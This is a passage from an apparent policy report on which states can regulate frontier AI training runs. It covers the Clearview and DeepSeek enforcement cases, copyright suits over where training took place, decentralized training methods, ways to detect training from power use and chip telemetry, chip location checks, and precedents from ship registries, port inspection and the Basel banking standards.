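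The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not obeyed its order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to nearly €96 million. Clearview responded to the Dutch decision by saying that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that European authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions. It filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could be held to account if they travelled to Europe.

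Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI about £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that British data protection law did not cover a service used by foreign police forces. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling. It held that Clearview's own processing was related to monitoring people in Britain, and that a private company was not exempt from the law just because its customers were foreign governments. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. Establishing jurisdiction had taken the regulator more than three years, and the fine was still unpaid.

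American courts had more effect because Clearview's business and assets were within their jurisdiction. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States. In 2025, a federal judge approved a class action settlement that gave the people affected a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time.

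DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had many more users in Europe than Clearview did, but it too denied that European law applied. On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the two companies behind its chatbot what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they had trained on it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy. Two days later the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, although people who had already installed it could reportedly keep using it.

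The Italian authority could act within days because the app was already on the market and two large companies with European businesses controlled its distribution. But it could not affect the training, which was over, or the weights, which DeepSeek had published for anyone to download. A second Italian regulator, the competition authority, had more success with negotiation. It began investigating DeepSeek in June 2025 for failing to warn users about false answers, and closed the case around the end of the year after the company promised clearer warnings.

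### Lawsuits over where the training happened

Copyright law has produced some of the clearest rulings on the place of training, because training involves copying and national copyright laws mostly cover copying on national territory. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on some of Getty's pictures. Stability AI's main company is based in London, so a headquarters rule would clearly have put the training under British law. But Getty dropped its training claim during the trial in June 2025 because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

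Getty then argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. It accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, and later gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about watermarks in some generated images. A week after the ruling, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics. If other courts agree with the Munich court, copyright owners could sue wherever a company stores a model, even if it trained the model elsewhere.

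Canadian news publishers, including the *Toronto Star*, the *Globe and Mail* and the public broadcaster CBC, sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024 for copying their articles to train its models. OpenAI argued that the court could not hear the case because the company had no office or servers in Ontario and had collected the data and trained the models elsewhere. In November 2025 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruled that the case could proceed, mainly because OpenAI did business with customers in the province. The court did not have to decide whether Canadian copyright law applies to training in another country, so OpenAI may still win on that point.

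ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, also in November 2024. OpenAI again objected that it had no office in India and that its servers and training data were abroad. The court deferred its ruling on this objection, made the location of the servers one of four questions for full argument, and appointed two experts to advise it. OpenAI also told the court that deleting training data, as ANI wanted, would conflict with its duty to preserve that data for lawsuits in the United States. In August 2025, OpenAI announced plans to open an office in New Delhi, which would give Indian courts a stronger basis for jurisdiction over it in future cases.

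The AI Act includes a rule meant to avoid the problem Getty had in Britain, where it had no comparable rule to rely on. A recital explains that any provider offering a model in the EU needs a policy to comply with EU copyright law, wherever it did the copying for training. A company that trains in Johor and sells in France would therefore need such a policy, although French copyright law might not cover the training itself.

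### Whether market access can change how companies train

The best argument for rules based on where a model is offered is that a company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make several versions of a product. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. It was earlier called the California effect, after that state's rules on car emissions. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* applies Bradford's five conditions to AI. The market must be large, and its government must be able to enforce its rules and willing to make them strict. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving the regulated activity elsewhere, and making separate versions must cost them more than complying everywhere.

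Josephson thought it about 80 percent likely that California could spread rules on training data or risk-based rules like the EU's in this way, but only about 20 percent likely for rules triggered by the FLOP used in training. One reason for the lower estimate was that Californians seemed to have little interest in regulating large models, which SB 53 has since disproved. The other was that a developer could copy a model partway through training, sell the copy in the strict market and continue training the original.

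For the Johor run, staying under the EU threshold would mean taking the copy before the end of the third day, when less than a tenth of the training is done. French customers would notice the difference. The AI Office might also treat both versions as one model, because it defines "model" broadly. Splitting the run therefore looks less attractive than Josephson feared, at least at present thresholds.

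Rules about training may even spread more easily than rules about finished products. A developer can easily turn off a feature for French users, but training a model more carefully for France than for Texas would require a second run. Repeating the Johor run would cost about $174 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, so a developer required to run a safety test costing a few million dollars during training would probably release the tested model everywhere.

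According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Signing doesn't show how much the companies changed their training, since many already had safety policies and the code, which they helped shape, was unlikely to require anything they couldn't do.

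Lancieri (2025) describes a tradeoff in *AI regulation*. Companies can exploit differences between countries' rules, but the market fragments if each government insists on its own. Lancieri expects groups of countries with similar interests to cooperate, and strong pressure toward isolation where interests conflict. A developer would find it harder to give up the combined market of such a group than the market of any one member.

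A developer can withhold a model from the EU market, and the guidelines describe how. If it clearly excludes that market and another company builds the model into a product sold there anyway, the other company becomes the provider and is responsible for a training run it had no part in. The developer can also train the model as it likes and decide afterward whether a European release is worth the trouble.

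In July 2024, Meta said that it would not release in the EU its next Llama models that could interpret images, because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. It still trained the models and released them elsewhere in September, under a license that excluded individuals and companies based in the EU. The dispute was mainly about data protection, and the AI Act's duties for such models did not yet apply.

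## Technical evidence on locating and observing a training run

A rule based on data center location assumes that a training run happens in one place. Most frontier runs have happened in one place for technical reasons, but those reasons are getting weaker.

### Why large runs have favored one site

At each step of training, every chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change to fit that data better. The chips then combine their results so they all begin the next step with the same model. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts these exchanges at several per second. If the connection between two groups of chips is slow, both groups spend most of their time waiting.

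Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers an extreme case in which volunteers train a copy of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), over home connections that upload 60 million bits per second. Training would require roughly 235,000 exchanges of data, each taking about eight days, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

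Companies with their own fiber can train a large model across several data centers. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way, on a network fast enough to keep the sites synchronized, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft, Google and others are now connecting sites that use about a gigawatt each, partly because it is hard to get 10 gigawatts of electricity in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to enlarge single sites first. The "linked data centers" clause in the US chip rules already covers groups of sites that work as one.

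### Training with fewer exchanges

Since 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind have been developing DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), a method that needs far fewer exchanges. Each site starts with a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for a fixed number of steps. It then sends out only the net change in its weights. For M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (weights at the last exchange − the site's weights now)

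A second optimization procedure uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site copies the result. If the sites share their changes once every 500 steps, traffic falls by a factor of 500, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss of quality. A later version sends the model in pieces while training continues and rounds each number to 4 bits.

In these versions, every site still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this wait by using a central coordinator that merges whatever updates have arrived, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and lets slower sites catch up later.

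Google DeepMind used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for models trained the ordinary way.

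Estimates differ on how much efficiency is lost by splitting training across sites. For the earlier, synchronized method, Epoch AI calculates that using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. The newer experiments showed no clear loss with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters, and results improved relative to ordinary training as the models grew. Nobody has published a comparison at frontier scale.

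The largest fully described experiment with the new method trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, it used 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/3,300 of the Johor run's total. Groups that pool computers over the public internet had reached between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that this was roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models at the time. The groups' runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. If both rates held through 2026, frontier runs now use around 250 times as much compute as the groups' runs.

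Epoch AI doubts that groups training over the internet will catch up this decade. It considers bandwidth a smaller problem for them than assembling enough chips. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) supports the point about bandwidth. In its simulations, one wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometer fiber carried 158 billion values per second at 5 bits each. At that rate, sending an update to a trillion-parameter model would take about six seconds. However, Reddy derived the 5-bit requirement from a network of only 22,000 parameters, and notes that nobody has measured how many bits a language model needs late in training.

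*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these internet communities from large cloud companies that train across several of their own clusters. The cloud companies currently matter more for frontier training, because a developer with contracts for three large data centers already has the chips that the volunteers lack.

### A run split across three countries

Suppose the San Francisco developer keeps a third of its chips in Johor and rents the rest in Norway and Brazil, about 33,000 H100s in each country. Suppose also that each country requires data center operators to report any training that uses at least 10^26 FLOP on its territory. Splitting the run may cost some efficiency. If the loss grows by the same proportion with each doubling of the number of sites, and reaches a factor of 1.5 at eight, three sites need about 1.24 times the original computation:

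1.24 × 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP per site

The run now takes 36 days instead of 29. Each site stays below half the threshold, so no operator has to report, although the model is as large as before. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, all three operators would have to report, and on the same assumption the developer would need 18 countries to avoid triggering a report. The lower threshold would also apply to many more ordinary runs.

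*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. It treats distributed training as the strongest argument against regulating through computing power, and warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. The usual remedy is for operators to report in a common format so that somebody can add up the parts. In this example, three governments would have to share what they know about one customer.

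Rules such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 count all the computation used to develop a model, which in principle avoids the problem because the total is the same wherever the chips are. But these rules depend on the developer to report the total accurately. If it doesn't, the evidence is in the records in Johor, Norway and Brazil.

Stopping the run also becomes harder. If the Malaysian police cut the power on the tenth day, the other two sites can continue, because each has a complete copy of the model and the newest version of DiLoCo lets training go on when a whole site drops out. The remaining 26 days of work would take about 39 with two-thirds of the chips. The coordinator runs on ordinary processors, so it could be in a fourth country that has no AI chips. An order to the developer would still cover all three sites and the coordinator. The Malaysian police might at least be able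 to seize a nearly current copy of the weights from the machines in Johor.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests several responses, including limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters and having internet providers search for suspicious transfers. Finding such transfers looks difficult. If the three sites exchanged 4-bit updates to a trillion-parameter model every ten minutes, each would send an average of about 7 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a large data center.

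### What an operator knows about its customer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) introduced the idea that operators could be record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what such companies could learn without reading a customer's code or data.

| Information | Do operators collect it? | What it can show | Can a customer falsify it? |
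|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment and login details | Yes | Who is renting | Much of it |
| Type of chips and hours of use | Yes | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training, and how much there is | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | The same, in more detail | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
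| Code, data and training settings | No | What the model is learning | Not applicable |

The bill may be the most useful of these, because operators already need it to be accurate. At full theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. An operator that rents them out for a week can therefore rule out a run of that size within its own data center. If it rents them out for a month, it knows the customer could do such a run, but not whether the customer did.

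An operator can narrow down which workloads may be frontier training runs by looking at patterns of chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run to keep tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with heavy, regular traffic among the machines and little traffic to the outside. Low outside traffic is already a less reliable sign, because a run split between sites has to send updates between them.

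Operators can easily shut off an account, and routinely do, but to shut off one particular model they have to look at what the customer is running. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on identifying foreign cloud customers would have relied on the information in the top row of the table, which customers can falsify most easily.

A bigger weakness is that the scheme needs a data center operator independent of the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the companies that own those chips could check the developers' reports. Google DeepMind trains in its parent company's data centers, and a second set of records from the same company adds little if a regulator suspects that company of lying.

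### Telling training from other work

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best comparable classifiers were about 95 percent accurate. They thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Three studies from 2026 have since tested this kind of classification with different instruments.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that distinguishes training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, the program was 98.2 percent accurate and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. Against the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent. The experiments used at most eight chips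 at a time, and the method assumes that nobody can alter the readings. That assumption is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a tenant, but not when a government monitors the cloud company, unless the chips have extra protection against tampering.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training from running finished models and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, and an improved detector still caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases. Monitoring every chip in Johor this way would require 100,000 probes.

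Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examine how much a single meter on a building's power supply could reveal. In a large training run, the chips all calculate and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. This rhythm drifts as machines slow down or heat up, and their detector tracks it with a technique from sonar. In simulations, two readings a second for five minutes were enough to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

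The most effective disguise the researchers found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model.

This result is the most encouraging for a host state because Malaysia could require such a meter on the supply cable and would not have to trust readings from the Texas company, the developer or Nvidia. Splitting the run between countries should not remove the rhythm in power use, since the chips within each site still exchange results at every step. But Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, and other work with a similar cycle also triggers the detector. A meter reading also does not reveal the customer's name or the size of the model.

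### Checking where a chip is

A rule about chips in Malaysia also requires a way of knowing that the chips are there. The leading proposal is to time a signal. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), helped introduce this method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with its own secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

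Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the test rules out distant places but does not reveal an exact position.

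Measuring network delay can locate a chip precisely enough to detect that it has moved from Malaysia to China, but it is much less useful for deciding which of two neighboring countries has jurisdiction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the precision as typically no better than the country level, though a landmark very close to the chip can improve it. Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a difference of 30 kilometers changes the delay by less than a third of a millisecond. Ordinary network equipment can easily add that much delay.

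Timing checks are technically possible now. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports a demonstration on Nvidia H100s, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how manufacturers could add this function by updating the chips' built-in software. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests to confirm the account.

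No US law requires these checks yet. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering including it in the annual defense bill. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Timing signals are only one of several mechanisms the department could choose, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that quotes the bill. Another is on-site audits, which the bill describes as "periodic". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an operator could prepare for a regular visit, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by coming at short notice.

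*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that timing checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also concludes that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention, and recommends combining them with physical inspections. The Megaspeed case shows one reason to do so. If 50,000 chips stopped replying, officials would need a physical inspection to find out whether the chips were in China or in boxes in a Malaysian warehouse.

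Location checks also would have missed the rentals by ByteDance and Tencent, because those chips were where their owners had declared them to be.

### Data centers in orbit

In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers, a plan SpaceX calls Starmind. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) lists the satellites as 70 to 75 meters in size, orbiting at roughly 500 to 1,000 kilometers. SpaceX is to deploy the first by 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*, so frontier training runs are unlikely to depend on them soon.

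A satellite at that height passes over many countries every day without coming under their laws. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. If SpaceX's satellites are on the US registry, as seems likely, the United States would have authority over the chips in orbit as well as over the company. A Shanghai developer that rented them would be using computers under American jurisdiction. With no host state to send inspectors or cut the power, a regulator would in practice have to work through the operator on the ground.

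### Facts that only one party can supply

| Fact about the run | Who has it first | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in the building | Staff at the site | Counting them; timing signals give a rough location |
| Power the building uses from second to second | Anyone with a meter on the supply | The meter is itself the check |
| Customer's account, number of chips and hours rented | Operator | The contract and payments |
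| Traffic between the machines | Operator | Equipment installed on the site's network |
| Total computation across all sites | Developer | Adding up the records of every operator |
| Training data, purpose and results of safety tests | Developer | Access to the developer's files, model and staff |

A regulator can gather the facts in the top two rows at the site without relying on a company's word, so they are good evidence against a false denial. If a developer claims that it is only running finished models in Johor, a meter and a count of the chips could cast doubt on that. Malaysia's right to install the meter comes from a location rule. Neither the meter nor the chip count would have revealed the run to Malaysia before it started.

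The operator's records connect the machines to a customer. Copies may be at the site, the operator's headquarters or both, so a regulator could obtain them under either a location rule or a headquarters rule for operators.

Only the developer knows in advance that data center bookings in three countries are for the same model, and only it knows what the model is for. It also has the test results that would show whether the model is becoming dangerous, which can't be determined from power use or network traffic. To get these facts, a regulator needs authority over the developer, either because the developer is headquartered in its jurisdiction or because it wants to sell there. But the developer also has the most to gain from misdescribing the run, and the best independent evidence for checking its account is in data centers that may belong to other companies in other countries.

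## What shipping and banking show about the two anchors

Shipping and banking regulators have already faced companies that can choose their nationality, as AI regulators do now. Shipowners have done so for most of a century, and at least one large bank arranged its nationality so that nobody supervised it properly. In both industries, the countries where these companies did business eventually had to respond.

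### How a ship gets its nationality

A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, known as the flag state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state sets its own conditions for registration. On the high seas, beyond any country's waters, the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, with exceptions such as piracy. In return, it must exercise effective control over the ship's technical condition, crew and administration. The nearest equivalent for a company is a rule based on its place of incorporation.

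The convention also requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the flag state, but does not define it. In a case decided in 1999, Guinea refused to recognize the nationality of the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because Saint Vincent had no authority over the ship's owner or operator. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument. Heidar (2026), the tribunal's president, explains in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* that the tribunal treats the genuine link as a duty to control the ship after registration, not a condition for registering it.

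Open registries, often called flags of convenience, accept ships with foreign owners. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) describes how the registries of Panama, Liberia and Honduras grew after the Second World War because shipowners liked their lower taxes and lighter rules. Trade unions worried that such states could not control ships whose owners lived elsewhere.

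The three largest registries now account for about 45 percent of the world's shipping capacity. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, puts Liberia at 447 million deadweight tons (the weight its ships can carry), Panama at 350 million and the Marshall Islands at 318 million, out of about 2.5 billion. With Singapore and Hong Kong, the top five have 58 percent. The ships' owners are often based in other countries. Greek shipowners controlled 5,124 vessels in January 2025, but only 562 flew the Greek flag, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

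### Inspection in port

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil. Liberia was responsible for the ship's safety, but the oil washed up in France. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports against international safety conventions. The agreement now has 27 active members, including Canada.

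A coastal state is sovereign in its ports, so its inspectors can board a foreign ship there and detain it until the owner fixes serious defects. Members of the Paris MoU can also ban ships that repeatedly fail inspection. The organization's annual report, *Port State Control* (2026), counts 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found defects in 60 percent of them, most often in fire safety, and 688 inspections (4.18 percent) led to detention. The members banned 19 ships. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* reports a record 35,546 inspections in its region.

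The Paris MoU also ranks flags on white, grey and black lists by their record over three years. The detention rates below are calculated from its figures for 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
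| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the white list, and the Marshall Islands does almost as well as Greece. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a small state can run a responsible registry with a few offices in major ports, private inspection firms and the power to strike off bad ships. The state also has a commercial reason to do so. A ship can qualify for less frequent inspections only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an international audit, so a registry that tolerates bad ships makes its flag less attractive to owners of good ships.

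Port inspection fails when a ship does not need the port. The "shadow fleet", which mostly carries sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, avoids the ports of countries that would inspect it. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate of about 600 tankers, 17 percent of the world's tanker fleet. Some fly the flags of states that knowingly shelter them. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes that other countries refuse to recognize such flags, which would go further than the tribunal has so far allowed.

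### A bank with no supervisor for the whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg and two main banking subsidiaries, in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. Its managers ran most of the business from London. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 US Senate report, describes how this meant no supervisor could see the whole group. Luxembourg did not supervise the group because BCCI did no banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks it licensed. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of the other two. BCCI also split its accounts between two auditors.

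Regulators knew this structure was dangerous. In the 1970s John Heimann, then New York's chief bank regulator, blocked BCCI's attempt to buy a bank there through a front man, because nobody could determine the group's true finances. BCCI later bought American banks through other people who posed as the owners.

In early 1990, BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England that they had found fraud and heavy losses. The Bank of England tried to rescue BCCI with money from Abu Dhabi, whose government and royal family owned most of BCCI. As part of this plan, it let BCCI move its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi. After regulators closed BCCI in July 1991, Abu Dhabi withheld the records and witnesses from British and American criminal investigators.

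BCCI is strong evidence against using the place of incorporation as an anchor. It is weaker evidence against a rule based on where managers work, because Britain had access to the managers and records for years and chose not to supervise the whole group. The move to Abu Dhabi also shows how much a regulator can lose when a headquarters leaves. If an AI developer moved its staff and files out of San Francisco, its training plans and safety test results could go with them.

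### The 1992 Basel standards

In 1975 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from major economies, issued guidelines on how home and host states should divide supervision. After BCCI collapsed, the committee turned some of these guidelines into minimum standards that its members expected each other to meet. Its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) starts from the principle that every international bank needs a home supervisor capable of overseeing the whole group.

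That supervisor must receive financial information on the group's worldwide business and check that it is reliable. It must also be able to block corporate structures that hide what the group is doing, and stop the bank from opening in particular countries. Before a bank opens an office abroad, both home and host supervisors must consent, and they should agree that each may gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory, including by on-site examination. If the host considers the home supervisor inadequate, it can either refuse entry or admit the bank under restrictions and supervise the local business itself.

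If frontier training were regulated this way, a home regulator would receive records from all of a developer's sites and could add up the parts of a training run split between Malaysia, Norway and Brazil. American inspectors could also enter the Johor data center, because Malaysia would have agreed to such visits before allowing the developer to train there.

The standards had critics from the start. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that they did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps banks could exploit. Zagaris (1992), in *Basle Committee on Banking Supervision Issues New Standards for International Bank Operations*, expected the main pressure to fall on small jurisdictions. By 1996, supervisors had met enough obstacles that a working group that included Basle Committee members made 29 recommendations for overcoming them.

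### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar design for AI, based mainly on the regulation of shipping, aviation and money laundering. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet international minimum standards and the ability to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that involve AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips.

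In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each country would license three things:

- frontier models, for example those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP;
- the companies that train them;
- data centers above a certain size, for example 1,000 chips.

Data center operators would have to account for their chips, refuse unlicensed customers and report frontier training. The Johor run would pass the threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, but Trager and colleagues expect the threshold to change as training methods improve.

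The scheme uses all three anchors. In the Johor example, the United States would license the developer, Malaysia would license the data center, and France would check that the model was trained in a certified country before allowing its sale. If Malaysia lost its certification, France would refuse the model even though the developer is American, and the Texas operator might no longer be able to send chips to Johor.

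Aviation already has a version of this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits countries' safety oversight, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of countries that fall short of its standards. Small countries could struggle to build their own AI regulator, so Trager and colleagues suggest that the new organization monitor companies on their behalf.

International penalties often fail because each government would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore allow the organization to require countries to impose the trade restrictions in order to be certified. A country that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certification. They concede that this stricter version would be harder to start, and that if a few large markets left, other countries could follow one after another.

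Trager and colleagues also recognize that powerful countries have conflicting interests in AI. The nuclear powers all wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, which made nuclear inspections easier to agree on. With AI, a government might use an inspection to learn a rival's technical secrets. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by having national regulators inspect their own companies while an international organization audits the regulators. But the organization would then depend heavily on what each government reported about its most valuable companies.

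Import bans are harder to enforce on software than on ships or aircraft. A border official cannot easily tell whether a product was designed with an uncertified model, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public.

The proposal also excludes military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws frequently exempt defense and national security, and that the rules in those areas are often unpublished. A government could therefore take a training run out of the civilian system by putting it under military authority.

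Certification is also less effective against countries that would be expensive to exclude. Barring ships from Cameroon costs European ports very little, but refusing American models and chips would be extremely expensive for France or Malaysia, however poor American oversight was. The scheme could put real pressure on a small host state, but much less on the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

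### How well the comparison fits AI training

Changing a ship's flag is mostly paperwork, and so is setting up a subsidiary to own chips. Moving a frontier developer out of its home state's reach is harder, as the Manus case suggests. Flags of convenience are therefore a better guide to how data center operators might behave than to how developers might.

A frontier run needs one of a fairly small number of large, modern data centers, much as a ship needs a port. But a ship goes to Rotterdam because someone nearby wants its cargo, so the port provides access to a market as well as a place to dock. The data center in Johor provides only a place to train, and a developer that dislikes Malaysia's inspectors can train in Norway without losing any customers. The success of port inspection therefore supports market rules at least as much as location rules. It also suggests that host states would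 need to act as a group, as the Paris MoU's members do.

There are also far fewer frontier training runs to inspect than ships. The world has about 116,000 merchant vessels, and the Paris MoU ranks a flag only if its ships have had at least 30 inspections in three years. A country that hosted three frontier runs a year would have nine in that time, too few for a meaningful ranking. But with so few frontier developers, a regulator could assign permanent staff to each one, which would be impossible with ships.

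A tanker can stay on the high seas, where normally only its flag state has authority, but a data center on land is always in some country's territory. Even when a ship enters port, the port state normally can't apply its laws to what the ship did on the high seas. In the *Norstar* case, Italy had a Panamanian tanker arrested in a Spanish port for selling fuel to yachts on the high seas. The tribunal ruled in 2019 that Italy had no right to apply its criminal and customs laws to those sales, even though the arrest was in port. Malaysia, by contrast, can regulate a training run in Johor because the run takes place in Malaysia.

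Detention is less useful against a training run, though, because a copy of the half-trained model may already be abroad, while a detained ship stays in port with its cargo. Ship inspectors can also check a fire door against a standard set by international conventions, but there is no comparable agreed test for whether a developer can safely continue training a model. In these respects a developer is more like a bank, whose money and records can cross borders quickly and whose condition is hard to judge without access to its files.

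### How much weight the precedents can bear

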